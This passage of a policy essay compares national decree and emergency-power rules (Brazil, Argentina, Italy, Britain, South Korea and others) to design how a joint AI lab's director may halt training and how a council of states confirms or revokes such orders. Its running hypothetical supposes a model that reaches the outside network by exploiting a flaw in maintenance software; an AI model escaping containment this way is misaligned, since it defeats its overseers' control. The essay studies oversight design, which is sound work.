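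South Africa's constitution raises the required majority in fewer steps. Under section 37, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and each later one needs 60 percent. The government has not used this power since the constitution took effect in 1997. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it instead declared a state of disaster under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month. It lasted two years. Like the tariffs on Canada, this suggests that an official will avoid a demanding procedure if an easier one is available.

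Under Article XXVII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, extending an emergency measure takes the same majority as adopting it, but a more senior body votes. In an emergency, the Fund's Executive Board can suspend certain rules for up to a year with 85 percent of the voting power. Only the Board of Governors, where finance ministers and central bankers sit, can extend the suspension, again with 85 percent and for at most two more years. The Executive Board can end it at any time by a simple majority. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes, so it can block a suspension or an extension on its own, but not a vote to end one. A joint lab could similarly require ministers, instead of delegates, to approve any order that lasts beyond a few months.

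The table below applies Ackerman's ladder to nine states with equal votes. The last column gives the matching rule under automatic continuation, in which the number of votes needed to revoke an order falls over time.

| Renewal | Share needed | Votes to confirm | Votes to revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Majority | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 60 percent | 6 | 4 |
| Third | 70 percent | 7 | 3 |
| Fourth and later | 80 percent | 8 | 2 |

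A training halt with six supporters would survive two renewals and fail at the third, and the model would restart because three states wanted it to. If the engineers still could not explain how the model had reached the network, the danger would be the same as at the second renewal. Ackerman was worried about governments that get used to detaining people, where the harm of continuing too long grows with time. The director's powers to suspend one member's access and to permit use of an untested model are closer to that case, so rising thresholds would suit those orders. For a halt, the founders could apply rising thresholds only after the evaluators had explained the incident, when states are more likely to be continuing the shutdown out of habit or for bargaining leverage.

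### Abstentions and the member under suspicion

The test ban treaty counts votes against the full membership, so an abstention favors the default, which changes along the way. A nervous government that abstains in the first four days helps prevent the inspection, but if it abstains on the progress report some weeks later, it helps the inspection continue. The US Congress counts only those who vote, so when 89 senators voted on overriding Trump's second veto in 2019, 60 votes would have been enough.

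A joint lab could use both methods. Revoking a halt could require five of nine votes regardless of attendance, so that governments with doubts can abstain without helping a restart. For a diversion of chips, the council could count only the votes cast.

Whether a member may vote on an order aimed at itself is a harder question. The chemical weapons treaty excludes both the accuser and the accused from voting, and the EU excludes the country facing a fine. The test ban treaty lets both states join the discussion "without voting". FAS reads this as a rule for states that do not sit on the Executive Council and would otherwise have no chance to explain themselves. On that reading, a suspected state with a seat could still vote, although the treaty's wording does not distinguish between states with and without seats.

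In the earlier example, the director of the nine-state lab suspended a member after someone tried to download the weights with its credentials. Under automatic lapse, with five votes needed to confirm the order, excluding that state from the vote hardly matters, because it would have voted against and a missing vote has the same effect. Under automatic continuation, excluding it matters much more, because it would have cast one of the five votes needed to revoke, and now all five must come from the other eight states. Lowering the revocation threshold to four would cancel this effect. Founders could lower it for the suspension of ordinary use of finished models and keep it at five for the block on copying weights.

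If votes are weighted, excluding a member can make the threshold impossible to reach. If the member with 40 of the 100 votes is under suspicion and excluded, the others have only 60, which is less than two-thirds of 100. The treaty must therefore recalculate the threshold from the remaining votes. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the member with 25 votes could then block alone, as the excluded member could before, because the other three have only 35. A threshold of more than half the remaining votes would avoid this, since those three could outvote the largest remaining member by 35 to 25.

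The treaty must also define which states count as targets. Every member loses something when training stops, and the data centre's host may lose the most, so excluding every state with a stake in the outcome would leave nobody to vote. The exclusion should cover only a state whose own rights the order suspends. That state should still be able to see the evidence and speak, because it may be the only one that can show someone stole its credentials.

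## What national decree powers show about the two rules

Few heads of international organisations have issued anything like a binding emergency order, but presidents and governments often do. Many national constitutions let them issue decrees that take effect as law immediately and are reviewed by the legislature afterwards. A joint lab's founders will have to decide whether an order lapses or continues if member states do not act on it. The drafters of those constitutions faced the same choice about decrees and legislatures, and Brazil has tried both rules.

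### Opposite defaults in Brazil and Argentina

Under the 1967 constitution of Brazil's military dictatorship, a presidential decree became permanent law unless Congress rejected it within 45 days. The assembly that wrote the democratic constitution of 1988 set out to weaken the president, and early in its work more than 70 percent of its members wanted to abolish these decrees. According to Negretto (2001), in *El constitucionalismo puesto a prueba*, they kept a version of them because Congress was slow and split among many parties, and inflation was rising toward 682 percent a year. But they reversed the default, so that a decree expired after 30 days unless both chambers approved it.

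Argentina adopted the opposite rule. Its constitution did not mention such decrees until 1994, but presidents issued them anyway. In December 1990 the Supreme Court upheld one that had forced people to lend money to the state, and ruled that Congress's silence was enough to keep a decree in force. President Carlos Menem had enlarged the court from five judges to nine that year. Negretto doubts that this explains the ruling, because the judges were practically unanimous and a judge Menem had not appointed wrote the draft. When the parties amended the constitution in 1994, the opposition asked for a rule that silence meant rejection, but did not get it. A 2006 law settled the question by providing that a decree stands unless both chambers reject it.

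Negretto (2004), in *Government Capacities and Policy Making by Decree in Latin America*, models how a president and a legislature bargain over decrees. In the model, how much a president can change the law by decree depends on the approval rule, the president's party support in the legislature, and the strength of the president's veto.

Invented numbers can illustrate how the three interact. Suppose policy runs along a line from 0 to 100. The existing law is at 40, the president wants 100, the median legislator wants 60, and legislators can only accept or reject a decree. Without a veto, the president can get 80 under either default, by the same arithmetic as in the school budget example. Under continuation with a veto that only two-thirds can override, the president needs the support of only a little over a third of the legislature. If the member of that group furthest from the president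 wants 75, a decree at 100 survives because 100 is closer to 75 than 40 is, even though most legislators would prefer the old law.

The veto is decisive here, as it is for American national emergencies. In Argentina in the 1990s, a president needed only a third of the senators to protect a decree from repeal. A Brazilian president needed a majority in both chambers to make a decree permanent. Congress could also amend the text, and an absolute majority of the two chambers voting together could override a veto. In the example, a Congress with those powers could move the law back to about 60.

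The model therefore predicts that Argentine presidents will get more of what they want from decrees than Brazilian ones, and Negretto finds that the history of the two countries supports this. But a comparison of only two countries cannot show how much of the gap is due to the default, because Argentina's president also had the stronger veto, and Menem had a disciplined party while Brazilian presidents had shifting coalitions.

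Each country's default reflected who held power when it was set. Brazil's automatic lapse was drafted by sitting legislators whom the president barely controlled. Argentina's rule that decrees continue if Congress is silent came from a court and then survived a negotiation that Menem dominated. A legislature strong enough to impose automatic lapse is probably strong enough to control decrees under other rules too. Parties also change their positions when they gain or lose power. After Menem's party lost the presidency in 1999, it began to demand express approval, while the new governing party, which had wanted that rule for years, defended treating silence as approval.

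A joint lab's director would have no veto over the council unless the treaty accidentally created one. Without a veto, the director in the example ends up with 80 under either default, as long as everyone votes.

### What Argentina's Congress did with its silence

In practice, Argentine legislators mostly did not vote on these decrees. Ferreira Rubio and Goretti (2000), in *Executive-Legislative relationship in Argentina*, found that constitutional presidents issued no more than twenty between 1853 and 1983, and that Raúl Alfonsín issued ten from 1983 to 1989. Menem issued 545 in ten years. Congress took no action on 88 percent of his decrees from before the 1994 amendment and 92 percent of those from after it. It repealed 2 percent of the earlier decrees and 5 percent of the later ones.

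The 1994 amendment was meant to restrain Menem and banned decrees on taxes, criminal law, elections and political parties, without exceptions. He still went on to issue more than 15 on taxes and related matters. Ferreira Rubio and Goretti classify a decree by what it does, and by that test Menem acknowledged only about half of his emergency decrees as such. A joint lab's treaty should likewise apply the emergency clause to any order that overrides a council decision, whatever the director calls it.

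The 90 percent silence is not proof that continuation restrains nobody. Menem's party held the Senate and nearly half of the lower chamber, or sometimes slightly more, so much of the silence under him was probably consent, though we can't tell from the numbers how much. Some political scientists argue that legislators often want a policy but not the blame for it, so they let the president decree it and say nothing. Others argue that presidents use decrees to get around a hostile legislature. Pereira, Power and Rennó tested both accounts on four Brazilian presidents between 1988 and 1998 and found inconsistent support for each.

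President Javier Milei has faced a Congress with far fewer of his own supporters, which makes his term a better test. In December 2023 he issued decree 70, which changed or repealed several hundred laws and regulations. The Senate rejected it in March 2024, but this had no legal effect because the lower chamber, the Chamber of Deputies, did not vote. Congress first used the 2006 law to end a decree in September 2024, when both chambers rejected one that gave the intelligence service extra money. In August 2025 they ended another, on merchant shipping, along with four decrees that Milei had issued under powers Congress had delegated to him.

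Congress also tried to change the default. In September 2025 the Senate passed a bill that would make a decree expire after 90 days unless both chambers approved it, and would let either chamber reject a decree on its own. The Chamber of Deputies approved the bill in general that October, but the clause with the 90-day limit narrowly missed the absolute majority it needed, and the bill went back to the Senate.

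Decree 70 was still in force a year later. The opposition called a session to end it on 15 October 2026, but the session failed because only 121 of the 257 deputies came and a quorum is 129. Muñoz (2026), in *Ocho bancas salvaron al DNU 70 en Diputados*, reports that Milei's bloc stayed away on the government's orders and that absences among the small provincial parties decided the outcome. Millenaar (2026), in *Con el quórum en duda, la oposición buscará derogar el DNU 70*, reports that the government had agreed the day before to restore limits on land sales to draw support away from the session. Galarza (2026), in *Por falta de quorum, fracasó la sesión convocada por la oposición*, adds that three provincial governors helped to block the debate.

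This is the walkout described earlier for a council of ten, in which supporters of an order keep it in force by leaving the room. The quorum rule let the absent deputies save the decree without voting for it, but it did not frustrate a clear majority. The 136 absent deputies outnumbered the 121 present, some of whom may have come for the other agenda items, on household debt and disability benefits.

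Time had also helped the decree. Congress had never approved it as a whole, but businesses had spent almost three years adjusting to the absence of the old rules, so repealing the decree had become more disruptive than keeping it. *Las regulaciones que volverían a regir si Diputados rechaza el DNU 70/23* (Chmois, 2026) lists the rules that rejection might bring back, which affect the supply of goods, internet services and foreign trade. After the failed session, the government was considering turning parts of the decree into ordinary laws, according to *Martín Menem defendió el DNU 70 tras la sesión fallida en Diputados* (Sturtz, 2026).

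The rejections have not made Milei cautious either. Andrés Snitcofsky, a journalist quoted in Perfil's *RDI* (2026), says Milei has used decrees far more than his predecessors Cristina Kirchner or Mauricio Macri. A revocation rule can work, as the intelligence funding case showed, but a president who expects to lose a few decrees may issue more.

### Expired decrees that came back

Brazil's 30-day limit was less strict in practice than it looks beside Argentina's rules, because presidents soon found that they could sign an expired decree again. After several challenges in 1989 and 1990, Brazil's Supreme Court allowed this unless Congress had specifically rejected the decree. The counts in the table come from Pereira, Power and Rennó's *From Logrolling to Logjam* (2006).

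| President | New decrees | Reissues | Reissues per new decree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarney, 1988–1990 | 125 | 22 | 0.2 |
| Collor, 1990–1992 | 89 | 70 | 0.8 |
| Franco, 1992–1994 | 142 | 363 | 2.6 |
| Cardoso, 1995–1998 | 160 | 2,449 | 15.3 |
| Cardoso, 1999 to 10 September 2001 | 103 | 2,587 | 25.1 |

Altogether, four presidents issued 619 new decrees and 5,491 reissues. Because the court let presidents reissue any decree that Congress had not rejected, a president could keep a decree in force until a majority voted against it. Brazil's constitution provided for automatic lapse, but in practice the country had automatic continuation, under which an order survives whenever O < r in the earlier notation.

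That also complicates Negretto's comparison. For much of the 1990s, a president in either country who only wanted to keep a decree in force could rely on Congress not acting. Vetoes, parties and the Brazilian Congress's ability to amend decrees must therefore explain much of the gap in presidential power.

Italian governments had also kept decrees in force by reissuing them. Under Italy's constitution, a decree-law loses all effect retroactively unless parliament converts it into an ordinary law within 60 days. In the short parliament of 1994–1996, governments issued around 700 decree-laws, most of them repeats, and parliament converted fewer than one in five. In October 1996 the Constitutional Court reviewed a series of waste decrees that governments had been reissuing since 1993. It ruled that a government may not reissue an expired decree unless it changes the substance or relies on new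 and extraordinary grounds.

The ruling worked. In the five-year parliament that began in 2001, governments issued a little over 200 decree-laws and parliament converted more than nine in ten. The rate was high partly because an Italian government can pressure members by attaching a vote of confidence to a conversion law, so that rejecting the decree brings down the government.

The Italian test would work fairly well for the halted training run. Suppose the halt lapses on Saturday because the council is split, and the director signs an identical order an hour later. Nothing has changed, so the treaty should treat the second order as void. If the engineers discover on Tuesday that the model exploited a flaw in the maintenance software, the director has new grounds and can halt the run again. The test works less well when the danger is real but unexplained. If the engineers have learned nothing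 new, the director cannot stop the restart, even though the run was halted because no one knew how the model had reached the network. A treaty could allow one repeat in that case, which is roughly what Brazil did next.

### Why decrees increased after Brazil's reform

In September 2001 Brazil's Congress amended the constitution. A decree now lasts 60 days, and the president can extend it once for another 60. If it lapses or Congress rejects it, the president cannot reissue it in the same legislative session. The amendment also bars decrees on some subjects, such as criminal law and seizures of bank accounts. If Congress has not voted within 45 days, the decree goes to the top of the agenda and blocks other business until members vote on it.

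In return, President Fernando Henrique Cardoso won a concession that decrees issued before the reform would remain in force until Congress voted on them, however long that took. He then signed 72 new decrees in the last six weeks under the old rules, compared with his usual rate of about three a month. If a joint lab's council ever tightens the director's powers, the new limits should also cover orders already in force.

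The use of decrees rose after the reform, although Pereira and colleagues had expected it to fall. Decrees made up 28 percent of the legislation that presidents proposed in an average month between 1995 and the reform, and 52 percent from then until the end of 2005. Presidents went from issuing about three new decrees a month to five, while the number of ordinary bills stayed at four. A regression on 130 months of data estimated that the reform raised the share of decrees by about 20 percentage points, after controlling for the president's popularity, support in Congress, elections and other factors. The estimate is only significant at the 10 percent level, so the true effect could be considerably smaller. But Cardoso's own use of decrees changed as soon as the rules did, so a difference between presidents is unlikely to explain the rise.

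They argue that the deadline helped the president. Under the old system, legislators could leave a decree undecided for years and extract favours while they avoided taking a position. After the reform they had to decide within 120 days, which gave them less time to see how the policy worked and to bargain over it. The president could also sign a decree to determine what Congress would be debating 45 days later. In 2005 decrees blocked the Senate's agenda in 65 percent of its sessions. The share of decrees that succeeded rose from 43 to 79 percent, although this figure counts those still under consideration as successes.

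The three acknowledge that a forced vote could have led to more rejections instead. They attribute the result to the president's other means of influence over Congress, such as giving ministries to allied parties and controlling when budget money is paid out. As those means weakened under Jair Bolsonaro and in Lula's third term, the effect weakened too, and Congress let many more decrees expire.

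Whether the reform failed also depends on what one counts. Pereira and colleagues reasonably leave out reissues, because thousands of repeats would swamp the new decrees. But a member of Congress who objected to government by decree would have had reason to count them. In early 2001 the president was signing around 80 decrees a month, nearly all of them reissues of measures that Congress had never approved. After the reform the total was about five a month, and a decree that Congress did not pass lapsed within 120 days. The reform ended presidents' power to keep a decree in force for years without a vote, though it did not discourage them from using decrees.

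The agenda rule is the main risk for a joint lab, because a director who struggles to get ordinary proposals onto the council's agenda might issue an emergency order to get a meeting within the week. The best defence is a narrow trigger, such as a model reaching the outside network, which a director cannot use to bring forward a new hiring plan.

### Approval as a formality in Britain

Britain's Covid-19 regulations are an example of confirmation when the official already has the votes. Under a 1984 public health law, ministers can make urgent regulations that take effect at once and expire after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. The 28 days exclude any period when Parliament is away for more than four days. Between January 2020 and March 2022, ministers put about 580 coronavirus-related instruments of all kinds before Parliament. More than a hundred of them took effect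 first and needed approval afterwards.

Neither house rejected any of those. The debates often came too late to matter. England's first lockdown took legal effect on 26 March 2020, and the House of Commons debated it on 4 May, 39 days later. That was within the limit only because the Easter recess did not count. By the time members debated the 1 June changes on 15 June, ministers had amended the rules again. Members could not amend the regulations, only approve or reject them as a whole.

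In September 2020, under pressure from their own party, ministers promised to hold votes in advance on significant national measures wherever possible. The Commons approved the second national lockdown by 516 votes to 38 the day before it began. So ministers could have held votes in advance on at least some of the most important rules from the start.

The requirement may have had an effect even though Parliament rejected none of the rules, since ministers may have dropped those they expected to lose. In December 2021 nearly a hundred Conservative members voted against requiring Covid passes at large events. The measure passed by 369 votes to 126, with opposition support, but the size of the revolt probably made further restrictions that winter less likely. Still, if the main argument for automatic lapse is that the official must win over the people who vote, Britain is weak evidence for it,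 because a government with a majority of about 80 did not have to win over many of them.

### The vote in Seoul

The most dramatic example of a revocation rule working comes from South Korea. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. The constitution lets a president do this alone, but requires him to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the National Assembly (at least 151) demands it.

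The army's first martial law decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police closed the gates, and soldiers landed by helicopter and broke into the building while staff piled furniture against the doors. Some members, including the speaker, climbed the fence. About two and a half hours after the declaration, members voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon announced that he would lift it about three and a half hours after the vote. The Constitutional Court later removed him from office.

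No confirmation period could have ended martial law as quickly as the vote did. If the constitution had said only that martial law lapses after a week without approval, the soldiers could have enforced it for that week. But the vote was closer than 190 to none suggests. If the police and soldiers had kept out another 40 members, the remaining 150 would have been one short of the number needed, however they voted.

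A revocation rule gives the official a reason to stop the members from meeting, because martial law continues if they cannot vote to end it. Under automatic lapse, a president who stops them from meeting also prevents the vote needed to confirm martial law. The constitution did not allow martial law to suspend the Assembly, but that did not prevent the attempt to stop members from meeting. In 2025 the Assembly changed the law so that soldiers and police need the speaker's permission to enter the building during martial law.

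An official can also remove the members lawfully. In July 1930 the German parliament narrowly voted to revoke President Hindenburg's emergency budget decrees. He dissolved parliament the same day and reissued the decrees in revised form a week later, when no parliament was sitting to revoke them.

A laboratory director has no soldiers and cannot dissolve the council. The likelier danger is that a technical order will keep the council from doing its work. An order that cuts a cluster off from outside networks might also cut the link the delegates use to meet, or bar the council's experts from the building where the logs are kept. The treaty should say that no emergency order may interfere with the council's communications, its premises or its access to evidence. Founders who choose automatic lapse need this rule too, because it protects the council's ability to revoke an order on the first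 Wednesday instead of waiting for it to lapse on Saturday.

### From parliaments to a council of states

Party discipline explains much of the British and Argentine records. Members of the governing party who vote down a decree damage a government their own careers depend on. Delegates to a joint lab's council take instructions from their governments, and none of those governments owes its office to the director. Confirmation would therefore probably be less automatic than it was for the Covid rules. The exception is a lab in which one member has most of the votes, such as Forethought's proposed project. If the United States picked the director and held 52 percent of the votes, it would have both the power to confirm the director's orders and a reason to do so, as the Conservative majority did with the government's rules in 2020.

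A director has fewer favours to hand out than a president, but does have some. Milei's government made concessions on land sales a day before the session on decree 70. A director could offer an undecided state more computing time, or earlier access to a finished model, in return for an abstention. The treaty could freeze such allocations from when the director signs an order until the council has decided.

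Courts are harder to replace, and a joint lab may not have one. Italy's governments stopped reissuing decrees because a court told them to and they obeyed. But courts don't reliably side with the legislature. Brazil's allowed reissues, and Argentina's treated the legislature's silence as enough to keep a decree in force. In a joint lab, the panel of three experts in the sample clause could decide whether a new order repeats an old one. A simpler safeguard is to require evaluators who answer to the council to certify a new fact before site staff carry out a second halt on the same run.

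Palanza, in *Checking Presidential Power*, doubts that rules alone achieve much. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru have very similar institutions, and all four constitutions allow decrees. Yet Chilean presidents almost never legislate by decree, while presidents in the other three countries do so routinely. Palanza argues that limits on the executive have no effect unless politicians and judges act to enforce them, and that they do so when they value their own right to decide. How much they value it depends on how long they expect to hold their posts and what they gain from them.

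By this reasoning, a council of states might do better than many legislatures. A delegate may leave after three years, but the delegate's government expects to remain a member and has paid for the machines. States that joined mainly for prestige, or that own a very small share, would have less reason to defend their votes.

Outsiders can make up for some of that indifference. In March 2008 Argentina's government raised taxes on farm exports by ordinary administrative decree, and farmers responded with months of strikes and roadblocks. In June the Supreme Court announced that it would rule on the decree. About a week later President Cristina Kirchner sent the tax to Congress, which rejected it in July. Palanza suggests that with less at stake the decree might have passed unnoticed. If a training run is halted, the contractor whose engineers are idle and the investors who are paying for them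 will similarly press the capitals to end the halt. But hardly anyone will lobby on behalf of a restricted visiting scientist, or for keeping an unexplained model switched off.

Parliaments also sit for much of the year, an advantage that a council cannot easily copy. The Korean vote was possible because nearly two-thirds of the members could reach the chamber at midnight. Even so, the House of Commons waited 39 days to debate the largest restriction on movement in its modern history. The fixed meeting dates proposed earlier would prevent such a delay, and the lab's council would have little else on its agenda. Its nine delegates might see two or three orders a year, while Brazil's Senate had to handle about five new decrees a month on top of its other work.

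National decrees differ from a director's orders most in their subject matter. A decree usually changes the law permanently, and people adapt to it, which is how decree 70 became harder to undo each year. A halt on training is less likely to become entrenched in this way because it leaves machines idle. An order that moves chips to another project is closer to decree 70. After six months the new team will have staff, results and supporters in several member governments, and the council will find it much easier to leave the order in place than to reverse it.

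## What happens to the order and the director after a refusal

When six of the nine states reject the training halt on Wednesday, the chips have already been idle for more than four days. The treaty has to settle whether the order was valid during that time. A refusal can end the order from the vote onward, which leaves the halt valid until Wednesday, or void it from the start, which means the director never had the power to stop the run. The difference affects who pays for the idle time, whether the staff who cut the connection acted lawfully, and what the lab has to restore.

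### Ending an order from the vote or from the start

Under an Italian law of 1926, which *The Decree-Law in the Pandemic Period* describes, a government decree could run for up to two years without parliament's approval, but it lost effect immediately if either chamber expressly refused to convert it into law. Italy's postwar rule, Article 77 of *The Constitution of the Republic of Italy*, is harsher because it voids unconverted decrees from the start.

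By the time a decree fails, people will have paid taxes or signed contracts because of it, so Article 77 also lets parliament pass a law to settle the legal relationships created under the decree. A joint lab that voided refused orders from the start would need a similar clause. Its council would then have to agree on the details, which could be harder than agreeing on the refusal.

It is simpler to end a halt from the vote onward than to void the order retroactively, which would achieve little except to create claims. The contractor could bill the lab for four idle days. The evaluators might have to delete the logs they copied under the order, although the council would probably want to read them.

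Money is different because the lab can still return some of it. If the director moved funds to urgent work and the council refuses to confirm the order, the lab should return the unspent money to the original project, along with anything it can recover from its own departments. Contracts with outside suppliers should stay valid, since suppliers cannot be expected to predict how nine governments will vote.

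When the council refuses to confirm the suspension of a state's access, the lab can make up some of the state's losses but not all of them. Suppose nine members are each entitled to a ninth of the computing time, and one is locked out for four days before the council refuses the suspension. The lab can make up the lost time by doubling that state's share for the next four days, which takes an eighth of each other member's time. If the state missed a deadline to reserve machines during the suspension, the lab can treat the deadline as met. Neither remedy requires a finding that the director was wrong to act, which matters because someone may really have stolen the state's credentials. But extra computing time doesn't help a hospital that lost a working model for four days, so the treaty would also need a fund for such losses.

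### Staff who carried out the order

The person on site who stops the machines cannot know how the council will later vote. If a refusal could make the order void, that person has a reason to call a lawyer first, leaving the model connected in the meantime. Under Italy's constitution, the government adopts its decrees "under its own responsibility". A joint lab could similarly bear the legal risk itself and protect anyone who carries out an order in good faith before the council refuses it.

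South Korea's courts are still working out where such protection should stop. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years for their parts in President Yoon's martial law. They had sent troops to the National Assembly and the election commission and organised teams to arrest politicians. The longest sentence went to a commander who, the court found, had learned in meetings beforehand that the purpose was illegal. The commanders received prison terms even though the troops withdrew soon after the Assembly voted. In November, however, the Supreme Court overturned the former prime minister's conviction for aiding the declaration, according to ABC News' *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-PM* (2026).

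South Korean soldiers must by law obey their superiors' orders. In *軍명령 거부절차 마련 검토…우선 이의제기→위법시 거부 가능*, 김 (2026) reports that the defence ministry has been considering a procedure in which a soldier who doubts an order would first object, so that someone can judge whether it is lawful, and could refuse it in certain cases.

Laboratory staff could use a simpler test, which is whether the council can reverse the step. Staff who doubt a halt order should carry it out and object afterwards. Staff ordered to delete the weights or send them to an outside agency should object first and wait for the council. If the council refuses an order, the protection should end as soon as staff know about the vote, so the chair should notify the site directly rather than through the director.

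### Restarting the halted run in stages

If a refused order were void from the start, the lab would in principle have to put everything back as it was on Friday night, including the faulty connection. If the order instead ends only when the council votes, the council can reject the halt and still require the lab to restart the run in stages, which the treaty could set out in advance.

| Hours after the vote | What the staff do | Check before the next stage |
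|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | Copy the logs and the model as it was when it stopped | The copies are complete and offline |
| 12 to 24 | Close every outside connection | The evaluators test that nothing gets through |
| 24 to 48 | Resume on part of the cluster, from a copy saved before the incident | The model makes no new attempt to connect |
| 48 to 72 | Resume on the whole cluster | The evaluators report to the council |

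Going back to an earlier copy guards against the chance that the model learned something from its time on the network.

At the earlier illustrative rate of half a unit a day, the loss over the three days is at most 1.5 units. The three days are worth that loss if they reduce the chance of a 100-unit disaster by 1.5 percentage points. Governments that have just voted against the halt may think the danger is smaller than that, so they should be able to skip a stage with the same five votes.

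The stages need a time limit so that they don't become a second halt. If the evaluators have not finished a test on time, the run should move to the next stage anyway, unless they certify a new fact, such as a failed test or another attempt to connect.

### What the director stands to lose

The treaty could impose no consequences on the director after a refusal. It could instead require a written account of the decision, bar the director from using the emergency power again on the same facts, trigger an automatic confidence vote, or end the appointment. Heavier consequences discourage careless orders but also useful ones.

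Suppose a director sees a 10 percent chance of a harm worth 100 units. An order would prevent the harm but lose 5 units by idling machines, so its expected net benefit is 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5 units. The states have a 50 percent chance of refusing the order, and a refusal would lose the director 30 units in salary and reputation, so the expected personal loss is 15 units. A director who weighs personal losses equally with the lab's would be 10 units worse off by issuing the order, and therefore doesn't issue it.

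If the director does not issue an order, nobody is likely to notice, because nine times out of ten the harm never happens and the council has no order to review.

More generally, if p is the chance of the harm, H its size, c the cost of the order, s the chance of a refusal and F what a refusal costs the director, this director acts only when

p·H − c > s·F.

The states would want an order whenever p·H exceeds c, which here means any risk above 5 percent. A director facing a personal loss of 30 waits until the risk exceeds 20 percent, and so issues no order when it is between 5 and 20 percent.

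The opposite worry is that the director will be too cautious, because the states pay for the idle machines but everyone will blame the director for a disaster. If the director ignores the 5 units that a halt costs the states, even a 1 percent risk will seem to justify one. The states would lose 4 units on balance each time, or 40 over ten such halts.

The table shows the smallest risk at which each kind of director would act, assuming the same 50 percent chance of refusal. The directors' personal losses are invented, apart from the 30 units used above. A confidence vote counts as a loss of 10 units because it removes the director one time in three.

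| After a refusal | Cost to the director | Director who counts the idle machines | Director who ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 percent | Any risk at all |
| Written account | 2 | 6 percent | 1 percent |
| Automatic confidence vote | 10 | 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Removal | 30 | 20 percent | 15 percent |

No single penalty suits both the careless director and the careful one. The confidence vote makes the careless director act exactly as the states would like, but it makes the careful one tolerate twice as much risk before ordering a halt. Automatic removal is too harsh for either. Founders who expect to appoint someone conscientious should keep the penalty small, particularly if a missed danger would do much more harm than a needless halt.

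The calculation assumes that the order has its full effect before the council votes. If the danger returned immediately after a refusal, the order would protect the lab only half the time and would have no net value, even without a penalty. The calculation also assumes that the states refuse good and bad orders equally often. If they refused bad orders more often, a penalty would fall more heavily on those orders, and the founders could justify a larger one.

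Unlike the other penalties, barring the director from using the emergency power again on the same facts hardly hurts the director. Its purpose, like that of the bans on reissued decrees, is to prevent the director from getting around the refusal. But someone must still be able to stop a model that the council has just allowed to restart. A deputy could hold the power over that run for thirty days, which would also give the council a second opinion from someone with less pride at stake.

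An automatic confidence vote would also distort the vote on the halt itself. Suppose five states want to end the halt, but one of them thinks the director is otherwise excellent. If refusal leads straight to a vote on the director's job, that state may abstain, leaving only four votes for revocation. A state that already wants a new director may instead be tempted to reject a halt it believes is necessary. Holding the two votes some weeks apart would help, though delegates would still know the second was coming.

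### A higher threshold for removal

Under *Article III* of MIRI's September 2025 draft, a simple majority decides whether an emergency change stands, but recalling the Director-General takes two-thirds. With all 15 members voting, eight can reject the change and ten can recall the Director-General. The draft does not require a recall vote after a rejection.

In a council of nine, refusing an order takes five votes and removing the director takes only one more. The six states that rejected the halt could therefore also remove the director. Founders who want real protection for a director who makes an honest mistake would have to require seven votes for removal or add a condition besides the vote count.

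The draft also penalizes unpopular orders, perhaps unintentionally, through reappointment. The Director-General serves four years and can serve one more term. Appointments also require two-thirds of the votes, so if reappointment follows the same rule, six of the 15 members can block it. A Director-General in the third year of a first term would therefore have good reason to avoid any order that annoys six governments, even if the treaty imposed no consequence for a refusal. A single longer term would remove this pressure, but the states would be stuck with a poor director for longer.

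### The dismissal of José Bustani

The body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty removed its first Director-General, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, in 2002. The case shows that a powerful member can get the head of an organisation removed, though it did not involve an emergency order.

The facts come from *Judgment No. 2232* of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. Member states had renewed Bustani's appointment by acclamation in May 2000, for a term ending in May 2005. In February 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked him to resign, and in March it put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. Seventeen members supported the motion, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes, two-thirds of all 41 members.

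The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where every member state has a vote. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to seven with 43 abstentions. Unlike the Council, the Conference counts only the votes cast, so fewer than half of the states taking part were enough. The Council's motion would also have passed under that rule, with 17 of 22 votes. A joint lab that wants its removal threshold to protect the director should therefore count it against the full membership and ensure that no other body can remove the director more easily.

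The American complaints included poor financial management and damage to staff morale. Bustani has long said that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have meant inspections there while the United States was preparing its case for war. The Conference's decision cited only a "lack of confidence" in him, which the tribunal found extremely vague as a reason.

In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful. It rejected the organisation's arguments that its director was not an ordinary staff member and that the decision was political and therefore beyond any court's review. The tribunal held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that states cannot end the term whenever they please. It left open dismissal for grave misconduct, but only after a fair procedure in which the director can answer the charges before an independent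 and impartial body.

By then Bustani had been out of office for over a year, and he did not ask for his job back. He received his salary up to May 2005, minus what the organisation had paid him when he left, plus 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. That is a small sum for governments determined to replace a director. A right to compensation after dismissal would do little to reassure a joint lab's director deciding whether to halt a run that the largest contributor wanted to finish.

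*Casenote*, a commentary on the ruling, points out that the head of an international organisation is not only an employee. That is a fair argument for letting states remove a director they no longer trust, and it is stronger for a joint lab, where the director can idle machines worth billions. The chemical weapons treaty gave states no express power to dismiss the Director-General, but a joint lab's treaty could. However, a clause that let the council dismiss the director for any reason would probably meet the same objection from a similar tribunal, so the clause should state the grounds for dismissal and provide for a hearing. MIRI's article gives no grounds for recall.

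### Michael Lodge's lost election

Michael Lodge never faced a formal penalty for his measures during the MV Coco protest. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded that the Seabed Authority's Council only took note of his report. In August 2024 the Authority's Assembly, in which all members vote, elected Leticia Carvalho of Brazil as Secretary-General over Lodge, who was seeking a third term, by 79 votes to 34.

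There is no good evidence that Lodge's defeat in August was delayed punishment for his measures. Critics had accused him for years of being too close to mining companies, which he denied, and members disagreed about how quickly to allow mining. Some governments may have objected to anyone serving a third term. The ballot was secret, so nobody can check whether the states that criticised his measures in March voted against him in August.

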